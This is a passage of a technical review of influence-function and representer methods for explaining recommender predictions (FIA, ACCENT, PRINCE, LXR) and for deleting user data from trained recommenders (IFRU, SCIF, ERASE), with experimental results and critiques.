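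Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* that products of an importance and a similarity are the only explanations of this kind that satisfy a set of axioms they consider natural. Their result supports the general form but doesn't determine which similarity to use.

### Representers against FIA

Tsai and colleagues compared their method with FIA on MovieLens 1M and on 284,867 Amazon ratings of video games. The models were MF and YoutubeNet, a two-tower model in which one neural network (a tower) turns information about the user into an embedding, another does the same for the item, and the score is the inner product of the two embeddings. The representer method treats both towers as fixed and explains only the inner product, so it misses any effect a rating had on the towers during training.

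For each prediction, they removed between 10 and 50 ratings on MovieLens, or between 3 and 15 on Amazon, and retrained. The table gives the average change in the predicted score over 1,600 predictions. The first number in each cell comes from removing the ratings with the highest positive scores, and the second from removing those with the most negative scores. Ratings ran from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 stars.

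| Data and model | Representers | FIA | TracInCP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, nuclear-norm MF | −0.225 / 0.160 | – | – | −0.002 / −0.002 |
| MovieLens, MF | −0.196 / 0.169 | −0.101 / 0.072 | −0.217 / 0.161 | −0.002 / −0.001 |
| MovieLens, YoutubeNet | −0.227 / 0.214 | −0.096 / 0.113 | −0.161 / 0.165 | −0.001 / 0.006 |
| Amazon, MF | −0.184 / 0.080 | −0.123 / −0.009 | −0.312 / 0.158 | −0.070 / −0.077 |
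| Amazon, YoutubeNet | −0.234 / 0.294 | −0.056 / 0.069 | −0.245 / 0.276 | −0.032 / −0.032 |

Representers outperformed FIA in every comparison, often by a factor of about two. TracInCP, a 2020 method that sums products of gradients from several saved stages of training, did even better for MF on Amazon. For MF it uses the same product of error and similarity as representers, so Tsai and colleagues interpret it as a combination of representers from different stages. They did not run the nuclear-norm model on Amazon because the full table of 575 million cells was too large.

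This result is consistent with FIA's correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with retraining, because those came from removing one rating at a time, while this test removed groups. FIA's inverse curvature gives less weight to ratings that repeat information in other ratings, but removing many similar ratings together can have a large effect. The MF model here also had no explicit penalty and trained for only ten passes, so it may not meet FIA's assumption that training reached a minimum.

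The examples for customers have the same weakness as FIA's. For a predicted rating of 3.37 for *Top Gun*, all six films in the representer explanation have negative scores, so they are reasons against the recommendation. The scores, which range from −7.70 to −13.48, also cannot be read as stars because they leave out the factor $1/(\lambda n)$.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they assume and store. The storage figures are for MF on MovieLens 1M with 64 numbers per embedding:

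| | FIA | Gradient Rollback | Representers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Other embeddings stay fixed, and the Hessian for the remaining two is invertible | Later updates would not react to the removal | Training with a penalty reached zero gradient |
| Extra storage | None | 128 million numbers | 0.6 million numbers |
| Quantity | Change in the score after removing a rating and refitting two embeddings | Change after undoing a rating's own updates | A rating's share of the current score |

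Gradient Rollback measures influence within one training run, so changing the order of the data can change its results. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes such run-specific measures from measures that treat the training data as unordered. FIA and representers use only the final model and the ratings it was trained on, but both depend on which solution training reached.

A representer term can also be read as a counterfactual effect, that of an extra training step rather than of removing a rating. Li and colleagues show that a similarity score equals the exact effect of one suitably chosen training step on a model with frozen features. In MF with fixed item embeddings, one extra gradient step on an old rating changes the new prediction in proportion to error times similarity, so ranking old ratings by this change gives the representer ranking. One-step and inverse-Hessian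 rankings barely agreed in Li and colleagues' experiment with pictures of clothing, so representers and FIA could list different films even if both calculations were exact.

Representers have therefore been compared directly with FIA, but Gradient Rollback has not, since neither Lawrence and colleagues nor Bhardwaj and colleagues included FIA. In 2025, *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* compared a new method, SPINRec, with FIA on MF, NCF and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs a user's history. SPINRec gave significantly better results for all three models.

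## From influential ratings to counterfactual explanations

Users see a ranking but not the predicted scores behind it. A past rating can raise a recommended film's score by 0.3 stars and still have little to do with why that film came first if it raised the runner-up's score just as much. Users therefore can't tell from a list of influential ratings what would have changed the recommendation. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small set of the user's past actions without which the system would have recommended something else. ACCENT, a method Tran and colleagues published in 2021, uses FIA's influence estimates to find such sets for neural recommenders.

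A list of influential ratings only requires the estimated influences to be in the right order. A counterfactual explanation is a claim about which item would come first, so the sizes of the influences have to be right too.

### Exact sums on a graph

ACCENT adapts an idea from *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019), which explains recommendations made from a graph that links users, items, reviews and categories. The recommender scores each item by its Personalized PageRank (PPR), the share of time that a random walk starting at the user spends at that item. At each step, the walk returns to the user with a probability of 15% and otherwise follows a link.

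The user's actions are the links that lead out of the user's node. To compare the recommended item $i$ with an alternative $j$, PRINCE first calculates scores in a graph without any of the user's actions. It then gives each action, a link to node $n$ with weight $W_{un}$, the contribution

$$c_n = W_{un}\left(\text{PPR}(n, i) - \text{PPR}(n, j)\right)$$

where $\text{PPR}(n, i)$ is the score of item $i$ for a walk that starts at $n$. Item $i$ ranks above item $j$ exactly when the contributions of the remaining actions add up to a positive number. Deleting some links makes the walk use the others more often, but this multiplies both items' scores by the same factor and can't change their order. PRINCE can therefore delete actions from the largest contribution downwards until the sum turns negative, and the result is the smallest possible set for that pair. It repeats this for every alternative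 and keeps the smallest set overall.

In a toy graph from the paper, a user's two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022 to the first item's lead over another item. The sum is positive, so the first item ranks higher. Deleting the first action leaves −0.022, so the other item then ranks higher.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on 500 Amazon users and 500 users of the book site Goodreads, taking replacement items from each user's top five recommendations. PRINCE's explanations averaged 3.4 actions on Amazon and 1.7 on Goodreads. A simpler method, which deletes the actions that contribute most to the recommended item's own score, averaged 4.6 and 2.2. For one recommended baby stroller, PRINCE's explanation was a single rating of a storage unit for baby things, while the simpler method's explanation contained five actions, starting with a rating of men's hair paste.

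On a scale from 1 to 3, crowdworkers rated the usefulness of 200 PRINCE explanations at 1.91 on average, compared with 1.78 for explanations that traced a path through other users. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the workers were imagining themselves as the customer rather than judging explanations of their own recommendations.

PRINCE's guarantee depends on the type of recommender. PageRank computes scores directly from the graph, so deleting a link and recomputing gives the scores the system would have produced without that action. A neural recommender would have to be retrained to get those scores, so ACCENT uses influence functions to avoid retraining.

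### Closing the gap between two items

ACCENT replaces PRINCE's contributions with the influence of a rating $z$ on the gap between two predicted scores. This is the difference between its influences on each score:

$$I(z,\ \hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}) = I(z,\ \hat y_{ui}) - I(z,\ \hat y_{uj})$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the gap matters. A model predicts 4.60 stars for film X, 4.40 for film Y and 4.35 for film Z, so it recommends X. The user has rated four films, with these influences:

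| Past rating | On X | On Y | On Z | On the gap between X and Y | On the gap between X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.27 |

P has the most influence on X, but removing it lowers all three predictions by about the same amount, so X stays first. Someone who deleted ratings in order of their influence on X would have to remove P, Q and R before Y's prediction exceeded X's, at 4.09 to 4.05.

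ACCENT starts with the gap of 0.20 between X and Y. Removing Q closes 0.12 of it and removing R another 0.10, so removing both puts Y ahead of X. It then tries Z, which trails X by 0.25. Removing S alone closes 0.27, so ACCENT returns the shorter explanation that without the rating of S, the recommendation would have been Z. S would come last in a list of ratings that influenced X. It matters because it lowered Z's score, as a low rating of a similar film might.

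In general, ACCENT takes its candidates from the user's original top 5, 10 or 20 recommendations, so that the replacement is still relevant to the user. For each candidate it sorts the user's ratings by their influence on the gap and adds them to a set $Z$ until

$$\sum_{z \in Z} I(z,\ \hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}) > \hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}$$

The method drops a candidate if removing the next rating would not narrow the gap. The smallest successful set becomes the explanation. The extra computation is modest. Comparing a recommendation with the other four items in a top five requires solving the influence equation five times, once for each predicted score.

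If the influences were exact and added up, ACCENT would find the smallest set for each pair, as PRINCE does. But they are estimates, and an estimate that is too large does more harm than one that is too small. If the true influence of S on the gap were 0.24 instead of 0.27, X would stay first and the explanation would be false. If the estimate were too small, ACCENT would add more ratings than necessary, but the recommendation would still change. ACCENT also compares only two items at a time, so a third film could overtake both, and the explanation would then name the wrong replacement.

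### Retraining without the named ratings

Tran and colleagues checked the explanations by retraining the model. They used the MovieLens data set of 100,000 ratings and kept the 452 users who had at least ten positive and ten negative ratings, which left 61,054 ratings. For each user, they generated an explanation, retrained the model without the ratings it named, and checked whether the predicted item had replaced the original recommendation.

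They did this for neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and for RCF, the recommender that adds known relations between items. Two of the comparison methods delete ratings in order of FIA's influence on the recommended film alone. "Pure FIA" deletes every rating in that order, while "FIA" skips those that don't narrow the gap to the runner-up. Another two do the same with RCF's attention weights, which determine how strongly the network draws on each past film. These are the results with replacements from the top five:

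| Model | Method | Explanations that held | Average number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Pure FIA | 54.2% | 9.1 |
| NCF | FIA | 56.0% | 8.0 |
| NCF | ACCENT | 57.3% | 4.7 |
| RCF | Pure attention | 73.0% | 9.4 |
| RCF | Attention | 77.0% | 3.6 |
| RCF | Pure FIA | 80.8% | 4.9 |
| RCF | FIA | 81.6% | 4.2 |
| RCF | ACCENT | 81.9% | 2.8 |

ACCENT's advantage over FIA is that its explanations are shorter. With NCF, ACCENT's explanations held for 259 of the 452 users and FIA's for 253. With RCF, the counts were 370 and 369. But ACCENT's sets were significantly smaller statistically, by about 40% with NCF and about a third with RCF. Its explanation for recommending *The Silence of the Lambs* contained only *Contact* and *Fargo*, with *Donnie Brasco* as the replacement. Allowing replacements from the top 10 or 20 changed the results very little.

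Even so, more than four in ten of the NCF explanations (statements such as "without these five ratings, you would have seen this film instead") were false.

Tran and colleagues also do not report two useful controls: how often the top recommendation changed when they retrained without removing any ratings, and how often it changed when they removed the same number of random ratings. The randomness of retraining may be enough to swap two films with nearly equal scores. Without these controls, it is hard to tell how many failures came from bad estimates and how many from noise in retraining, or how many successes were luck.

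### Good order, wrong size

For NCF, FIA's estimated influences had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual changes in score. Their root mean square error was 0.36. Guessing the average change every time would have been slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.34, the standard deviation of the actual changes.

The two findings are compatible, because correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are the right size. If 0.77 is a Pearson correlation over the same cases, rescaling and shifting the estimates by the best constants would cut the typical error to about 0.22. In that case, most of the squared error would come from estimates that are consistently too large or too small, which doesn't change a ranking but can make a comparison with a fixed gap wrong. For RCF, the typical error was 1.17 and the standard deviation 3.7, so the estimates were much more useful, and more of the explanations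 held.

Tran and colleagues blame the NCF errors partly on FIA's assumption that removing a rating changes only the embeddings of the user and the item. Updating more parameters might help but would take more computation. They also found that ACCENT sometimes overestimates the influence of a set and stops too early. They propose retraining once ACCENT stops, checking whether the recommendation has changed, and adding more ratings if it has not. This would make the explanations reliable, up to the noise in retraining, but would lose much of the speed that made influence functions attractive.

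The way ACCENT chooses ratings is likely to cause some overestimation. It picks those with the largest estimated influence on the gap, and when estimates contain errors, the largest ones tend to be too high.

### When influences do not add up

Adding up the influences of a set of examples is a further approximation. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such sums with logistic regression on five data sets, including the spam, hospital and handwriting data from the 2017 paper. For each data set they built up to 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They made many groups difficult by choosing examples that shared a feature, clustered together or had a large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group.

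The summed influences ranked the groups very well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the sums were often far from the actual effects and usually too small. A Newton step for the whole group was much more accurate. Summed influences are therefore useful for finding which group matters most, but less helpful for ACCENT, which tests whether a particular sum exceeds a particular gap.

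Sums fail most clearly for examples that resemble each other, like the two identical 5-star ratings in the earlier example. For $k$ identical examples, each with leverage $h$, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton step equals the summed influence divided by

$$1 - kh$$

When each copy has a leverage of 0.01, the sum is 5% too small for five copies and 50% too small for fifty.

This explains why Tran and colleagues cut RCF's fifty training examples per interaction to one. All fifty contained the same user and the same liked film, so ACCENT would have had to add up the influences of fifty very similar examples to estimate the effect of forgetting that film. Tran and colleagues instead paired each liked film with the disliked film that shared the most relations with it, so the one remaining example also carried information about the disliked film.

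Sums can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a user has rated ten comedies, five with 5 stars and five with 3, and two horror films, with 4 stars and 3. In a model without a penalty, where all comedies share one embedding and all horror films another, the fitted values are the averages, 4 and 3.5. A new comedy-horror film takes half its score from each, so its prediction is 3.75. Now consider a group of three 5-star comedies and the 3-star horror film:

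| | Three comedies | Horror film | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of estimated influences | +0.150 | −0.125 | +0.025 |
| Actual influence | +0.214 | −0.250 | −0.036 |

Both parts are too small, but the horror film's estimated influence is only half its true size because the film's leverage is one half. Going by the estimates, the group raised the prediction, when in fact the group lowered it. Koh and colleagues constructed data sets with the same kind of reversal and concluded that the strong correlations on real data are not guaranteed.

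Tran and colleagues argue that summing influences is acceptable because counterfactual sets are small. In FIA, however, their size should be measured against the user's own history, not the whole data set. An NCF explanation of 4.7 ratings is about 3.5% of the average history of 135 ratings in their sample. For a user with the minimum of 20 ratings, it would be nearly a quarter.

Adding a second-order term can improve the sum. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) derived one that captures how the examples in a group interact through their shared curvature. When they removed half of the training images from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the new estimates' correlation with retraining was more than 55% higher than that of the ordinary sums. For deep networks, neither version gave good estimates. The correction is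 therefore promising for the user's half of a matrix factorisation (MF), where the loss is quadratic, but there is less reason to expect it to help with NCF.

### Editing the history of a fixed model

A newer benchmark appears to show that ACCENT works badly even for MF. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared eleven explanation methods on six recommenders. One of their tests deletes the actions that an explanation names and checks whether the recommended item drops out of the user's top three. The results for MF, with the average number of deletions in brackets, were:

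| Data | PRINCE | ACCENT | LXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 14% (10.3) | 18% (1.0) | 81% (11.2) |
| Yahoo music | 17% (4.0) | 27% (0.9) | 71% (2.5) |
| Amazon fashion | 21% (0.4) | 26% (0.5) | 74% (1.8) |

LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations) is a 2024 method that trains a separate network to explain recommendations. The network takes a user's history and a recommended item, and gives each past item a score between 0 and 1. During training, it repeatedly queries the recommender with edited histories to learn which deletions push the recommended item down the ranking. In the benchmark, LXR deleted every past item with a score above 0.5.

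These tests do not retrain the recommender. Nguyen and colleagues keep its parameters fixed and edit only the history that it receives as input. This is possible because their version of MF does not store a separate embedding for each user. Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026), in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, describe a model of this type, which builds the user's embedding from the history at the moment of prediction. If each past item $j$ adds a vector $w_j$, the raw score of a new item $i$ is

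$$s_{ui} = \sum_{j \in \text{history}} w_j^\top q_i$$

Deleting item $j$ from the input lowers this score by exactly $w_j^\top q_i$. The effects of several deletions add up exactly, as in PRINCE, and no influence function is needed.

An influence function estimates how the learned vectors $w$ and $q$ would have differed if training had never used the interaction, with the input to the prediction unchanged. When all users share the model's parameters, removing one interaction among hundreds of thousands from the training data barely changes those vectors, but deleting it from the input can change the score a great deal.

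Both counterfactuals are legitimate. Editing the input shows what a service would recommend if a customer cleared a film from their history, while retraining shows what it would recommend if it had never learned from that customer's rating of the film. But a test that edits the input cannot show whether an estimate of the effect of retraining is accurate, and it favours LXR, which was trained on the same kind of edit.

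The benchmark also tests ACCENT on a harder task than the one it was designed for. ACCENT's published rule stops adding ratings as soon as one other item is expected to overtake the recommendation. A film that falls from first to second meets that condition but is still in the top three. On MovieLens, ACCENT stopped almost immediately, averaging 0.9993 deletions, which corresponds to exactly one deletion in all but one of 1,500 explanations.

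Other results suggest that this stopping point, more than the order of the ratings, caused the low score. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted each user's history in ten equal steps, from the most important items to the least. The recommended film stayed in the top three for an average of 1.9 steps with ACCENT's order and 1.3 with LXR's, a much smaller difference than the one between 18% and 81%.

Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, got the opposite ranking on MovieLens 1M. Their recommender was a variational autoencoder, and an explanation succeeded if it pushed the top film out of the top five with at most 50 deletions. ACCENT succeeded in 99% of cases with an average of 10.4 deletions, and LXR in 93% with 15.9. These results do not contradict the benchmark's, because the recommender, target and deletion limit all differ, but together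 the two studies show that a success rate means little without those details.

### How long an explanation can be

Ten or eleven films is a lot for a customer to read in an explanation. Varasteh and colleagues expect that people would struggle with more than five, although they have not tested this with users. On MovieLens 1M with MF, they had to delete an average of 29 films in LXR's order before the top recommendation fell by ten places. For 19% of users, no number of deletions in that order was enough.

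LXR's choices were only partly responsible. For MovieLens users for whom LXR needed no more than 20 deletions, Varasteh and colleagues searched for the smallest set of deletions that would work when the target was a random top-ten item. Even these sets averaged seven films, because removing a few ratings does not erase a taste that dozens support. A version of LXR trained on top-ten items averaged ten.

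There may also be more than one smallest set. Varasteh and colleagues compared LXR's sets with those from a simple method that deletes the past films whose embeddings are most similar to the target's. The two methods often needed similar numbers of deletions but chose largely different films. A counterfactual explanation can therefore be true without giving the only reason for a recommendation, since another set of films may explain it equally well.

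Cahlik and colleagues tried to shorten the explanations by asking language models to summarise the deleted films in a phrase, such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s". After further training, the models' summaries of ACCENT's sets matched 40% to 49% of the deleted films. The summaries are easier to read, but users can no longer see from them which deletions would change the recommendation.

### Popular films in ACCENT's explanations

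If several sets would work, the choice between them can introduce bias. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, asked whether the items in ACCENT's explanations are about as popular as the rest of the user's history. They used a neural recommender closely related to NCF, with 500 users from MovieLens 1M and 500 from Amazon's video game ratings. Half of each group mostly liked popular items and half mostly liked obscure ones.

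Hasami and Mansoury found that the items in the explanations differed in popularity from those in the users' histories. They attribute this to popular items receiving more updates during training and so gaining more influence. FIA's formula for MF gives no direct weight to the number of people who rated a film, but popularity can still affect the computed influence through the embeddings. For instance, a penalty on large embeddings shrinks those of rarely rated films the most, which makes predictions less sensitive to a user's ratings of those films. Hasami and Mansoury did not test which mechanism caused the difference.

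Their remedy removes unusual items from a user's history before running ACCENT. A language model writes a short profile of the user's taste, and the procedure drops the items whose removal changes that profile most, five per user on MovieLens and one on Amazon. The average squared difference in popularity between the explanations and the users' histories fell from 0.012 to 0.008 for MovieLens users with obscure tastes, and from 0.017 to 0.014 for those with popular tastes. Most of the improvements were not statistically significant. For Amazon users with obscure tastes, a second measure of the mismatch more than doubled.

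The filter also left more MovieLens users without any explanation (21% instead of 15%), because it removed some items that would have changed the recommendation. If a blockbuster that someone watched once with friends determined the next recommendation, an explanation that leaves it out may seem closer to the user's taste but is less faithful to the model.

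## Deleting users' data from a trained recommender

A counterfactual explanation describes what a model would recommend without certain ratings, but the service keeps using the model trained on them. Some users want those ratings removed, and European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A model can retain what it learned from a rating after the company has deleted the record. Companies also have reasons to remove the effects of some data, such as ratings from spam accounts. Researchers call removing the effects of data from a trained model unlearning.

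For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. Deletion requests affected the companies' models only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take up to a day.

### From an estimate to an update

Koh and Liang's formula estimates how the parameters would change without a training example, so a service can simply make that change. To delete a set $R$ of the $n$ training ratings, it adds up their gradients and replaces the parameters $\hat\theta$ with

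$$\theta' = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \sum_{z \in R} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Deleting a user's data requires one solve per request, and the model then uses the new parameters for all future predictions, whereas explaining predictions requires a new solve for each one.

Deletion also requires more accuracy than ranking. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, the formula ranked the numbers correctly, but using it to delete the 10 moves the fit from 5 to 3.75 instead of 3.33. Anyone who knows the other three numbers can then work out the deleted one from the updated fit. If the deleted number was $y$, the updated fit is $3.125 + 0.0625y$, so a fit of 3.75 means that $y$ was 10.

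Deletion must also correct every parameter that a deleted rating affected. FIA can explain a recommendation by varying only two embeddings because the prediction uses no others. But a user's rating of *Dumbo* also influenced the film's embedding, which affects predictions for other users.

### Spillover in LightGCN

In *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented a deletion method called IFRU. They pointed out that in some recommenders, deleting a rating changes the predictions for the remaining data even if the parameters stay the same.

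LightGCN is one of these. It treats the data as a graph that links users to the items they liked. Each user $u$ has an embedding $p_u$ and also a second vector, built from the embeddings of the items that $u$ liked:

$$p_u^{(1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ liked and $N_i$ is the set of users who liked item $i$. Items get a second vector in the same way, and each further layer repeats this step. With one layer, LightGCN averages the user's two vectors and the item's two vectors, then takes the inner product of the averages.

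Suppose a user liked four films, and nine people, including the user, liked each one. Each film enters the user's second vector with a weight of $1/\sqrt{36} = 0.167$. If the user deletes one of the four, the weights of the other three rise to $1/\sqrt{27} = 0.192$. The deleted film's weight also rises by 6% in the vectors of the eight other people who liked it, so their predictions change before any retraining.

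IFRU therefore splits the change in the training loss into two parts. Let $f(u,i;D)$ be the prediction when the model uses data $D$, let $\ell$ be the loss on one prediction, and let $C$ be the remaining ratings whose predictions change when the links disappear:

$$L_d = \sum_{R} \ell\big(f(u,i;D),\, y_{ui}\big), \qquad L_s = \sum_{C} \Big[\ell\big(f(u,i;D),\, y_{ui}\big) - \ell\big(f(u,i;D \setminus R),\, y_{ui}\big)\Big]$$

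$$\theta' = \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left(\nabla L_d + \nabla L_s\right)$$

The gradient of $L_d$ gives the direct influence, which comes from removing the deleted ratings' own loss. The gradient of $L_s$ gives the spillover influence, which adjusts the embeddings to the changed graph. When Zhang and colleagues left out the spillover term for LightGCN, IFRU recovered far less of the accuracy that retraining achieved.

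In MF, the prediction $p_u^\top q_i$ depends only on the embeddings. With the embeddings fixed, deleting ratings from the data does not change the prediction, so $C$ is empty and the spillover term is zero. Deleting a rating still affects other users' embeddings, but the direct term already includes that effect through $H^{-1}$.

For LightGCN with one layer, Zhang and colleagues define $C$ as the remaining ratings that share a user or an item with a deleted one. Under the formula's weights, however, a deletion affects more ratings than these. Each of the eight other fans has a new second vector, which changes the predictions for every film that person has rated. Because $C$ leaves out some of these ratings, the spillover term is itself an approximation. The omission matters little for popular films, because losing one of 6,000 fans changes a film's weight by less than 0.01%.

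### Choosing the embeddings to update

To save time, IFRU can hold most embeddings fixed. It scores each user and item by how much a deletion is likely to affect them. In an example from the paper, a user with five ratings deletes one and gets a score of 1/5, while the item, which had three ratings, gets 1/3. Another user who rated the same item and has four ratings gets $1/3 \times 1/4 = 1/12$. If several deletions affect the same user or item, IFRU adds the scores. It then updates the embeddings with the highest scores, taking a chosen share of the users and items in the deleted ratings and a chosen share of their neighbours.

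The scores are rough because they depend only on the number of ratings. If an MF model already fits a rating perfectly, deleting that rating doesn't change the model, but the rating's user and item still get the same scores as they would for any other rating.

IFRU can cover more of the model than FIA because it starts from the deleted ratings rather than a single prediction, and can include every user and item connected to them. In its main MF tests, IFRU updated all the users and items in the deleted ratings and all their neighbours. In a separate test on BookCrossing, a set of book ratings, leaving out every neighbour removed at least five sixths of the parameters from the calculation and barely affected average accuracy. However, small changes spread over many embeddings could still carry information about a deleted rating.

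### Erasing flipped labels

Zhang and colleagues tested IFRU by deleting bad data. For MF, they flipped 2% of the training labels, swapping likes and dislikes, trained the model on the mix of correct and flipped labels, and then deleted the flipped ones. This deletion should raise accuracy, which a clumsy update is less likely to do. A test that deleted good data would show little, because accuracy usually drops whether the update is clumsy or not.

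The table shows the results for MF on Amazon electronics ratings. The measure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a random liked item above a random disliked one:

| Test ratings | Before deletion | After retraining | After IFRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6192 | 0.6266 | 0.6263 |
| User or item appears in the deleted data | 0.6314 | 0.6416 | 0.6403 |
| User and item both appear in the deleted data | 0.6359 | 0.6674 | 0.6608 |

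Across all test ratings, IFRU achieved 96% of the gain from retraining, but it achieved only 79% for the ratings most exposed to the flipped labels.

IFRU was more than 250 times as fast as retraining on BookCrossing. For matrix factorization, it took at most 0.016 seconds, compared with 12 to 17 seconds for retraining. For LightGCN, it took at most 0.6 seconds, compared with two to three minutes. RecEraser, which divides the data into parts and retrains only the affected ones, was slower than full retraining because the deleted ratings were spread over every part.

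Equal accuracy does not prove that the data was deleted from the model, because AUC is an average, and two models with the same AUC can give one person very different recommendations. In this test, the ratings were also deleted in one large batch, so the result cannot show whether the model still contains traces of any particular rating.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the Hessian is positive definite and the training loss is strongly convex, and they suggest damping for non-convex models. MF violates both assumptions because rotating the user and item embeddings together leaves its predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the error becomes negligible as the data set grows. This is plausible for parameters that all ratings share, but a user's embedding depends mainly on that user's own ratings. If a user has ten ratings, deleting one leaves much the same leverage error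 whether the service has a thousand users or a million.

### Updating only the user who asks

In *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed SCIF, which updates only the embedding of the user who requests a deletion. They chose this because, when they removed up to 10% of the users from MovieLens 1M and retrained recommenders, the main change was in the removed users' embeddings.

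SCIF also puts a substitute $\bar z$ in place of each deleted rating $z$, with the same user and item but the user's average rating. With $H$ now a sum over the ratings instead of an average, the update is

$$\theta' = \hat\theta + H^{-1}\left(\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(\bar z, \hat\theta)\right)$$

The substitute is meant to preserve the benefit that the link between user and item brings to other users' recommendations. But if a user whose average rating is 4 stars deletes a 4-star rating, the substitute equals the deleted rating, so the two gradients cancel and SCIF leaves the model unchanged.

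Leaving the item embeddings unchanged is a bigger problem when a user wants all their data deleted. The service could then discard the user's embedding without any calculation, but any information the model still holds about that user is in the item embeddings and any shared weights, which SCIF does not update.

Li and colleagues assumed a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss and added a correction for training that stopped short of a minimum. They tested SCIF on LightGCN and on neural matrix factorisation, a variant of NCF. On the neural model, SCIF deleted 5% of users 28.5 times as fast as retraining. An ordinary influence function, which updates all parameters, was 7.7 times as fast as retraining.

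However, SCIF lowered ranking quality. On MovieLens, the neural model's average NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 for the top ten recommendations, was 0.527 both before deletion and after retraining without 2.5% of the users, but 0.478 after SCIF. This drop of 0.049 is hard to reconcile with the description of the method, because if only 2.5% of the users get new embeddings, an average over all users can fall by at most 0.025.

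To test whether the data were gone, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the embeddings whether a rating had been in the training data. For the neural recommender trained on MovieLens, the network's AUC was 0.80 before deletion. After 5% of users were deleted, it was 0.58 with SCIF and 0.57 with retraining, where 0.5 means guessing. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack might still find traces of the deleted data. Li and colleagues also included the deleted ratings in the network's examples of ratings outside the training data, which may have made the deletion look more complete than it was.

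In the flipped-label test on Amazon with MF, SCIF achieved 64% of the gain from retraining when measured over all test ratings, well below IFRU. On the most exposed ratings, SCIF achieved 94%, compared with 79% for IFRU.

### Choosing what to disclose

Influence functions can also help before the final model exists. At the AAAI conference in 2024, Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Would You Like Your Data to Be Trained?*, proposed that users state how unwilling they are to let a recommender learn from each past item, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $o_k$ is 1 when training uses item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_k$ is the user's unwillingness, the method tries to maximise

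$$-(\text{prediction loss for the user}) - \lambda \sum_k o_k \beta_k$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the user's wishes get relative to accuracy. The system may still use an item that the user would prefer to withhold if it improves their recommendations enough.

A user with 20 past items has more than a million possible selections, and other users' selections affect the same model. Wang and colleagues treat this as a game and look for a solution in which no user would do better by changing only their own selection. They cannot retrain the model for every combination, so they train it on one reference selection and use influence functions to estimate the prediction loss for the others.

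These estimates get worse as a selection differs more from the reference. The improved version trains on several reference selections and starts each estimate from the one that differs from the new selection on the fewest items. If the references for a user with four items are "use all four" and "use the first two", it would start from the second reference to estimate the effect of using only the first item. Wang and colleagues prove that adding references never raises their upper bound on the error, although each one requires another round of training.

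Estimation errors matter less for this use than for deletion. The service trains the final model only on the selected data, so a bad estimate can worsen the selection but cannot leave traces of the withheld items in that model.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

ERASE tests many small deletions in a row, as a real service would receive them. One scenario removes users' interactions with sensitive items, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction, one user at a time. The other removes spam from batches of 256 fake accounts. Researchers in 2020 also used influence functions to make attacks with false data more effective.

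Lubitzsch and colleagues compared seven deletion methods on nine data sets, and four of the seven use influence functions. SCIF was the most consistent of all seven, but its results still varied widely:

| Test | Measure | Retraining | SCIF | Retraining time | SCIF time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive films, MF | Users still shown a sensitive item | 0.06% | 0.98% | 111 min | 0.12 min |
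| Sensitive groceries, DNNTSP | Users still shown a sensitive item | 37% | 82% | 1,442 min | 0.02 min |
| Shopping spam, SR-GNN | NDCG | 42.3% | 42.3% | 1,442 min | 1.2 min |
| Music spam, NARM | NDCG | 81.4% | 77.6% | 1,288 min | 129 min |

In the shopping test, spam had lowered NDCG to 41.4%, and SCIF repaired all the damage. In the music test, the damaged model scored 77.0%. SCIF repaired only about 14% of that damage and was just ten times as fast as retraining. Most methods fell short of the standard used by Lubitzsch and colleagues, who consider a method ready for use if it is at least a thousand times as fast as retraining and about as effective.

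The grocery row also shows that people can keep seeing sensitive items after full retraining. *TRU* (2026) similarly found that after a clothing recommender was retrained without certain users' data, the items linked to those users still appeared in top-20 lists 82% to 88% as often as before, because other customers' purchases kept them popular. Whether an item still appears is therefore not evidence of whether deletion removed every trace of the data.

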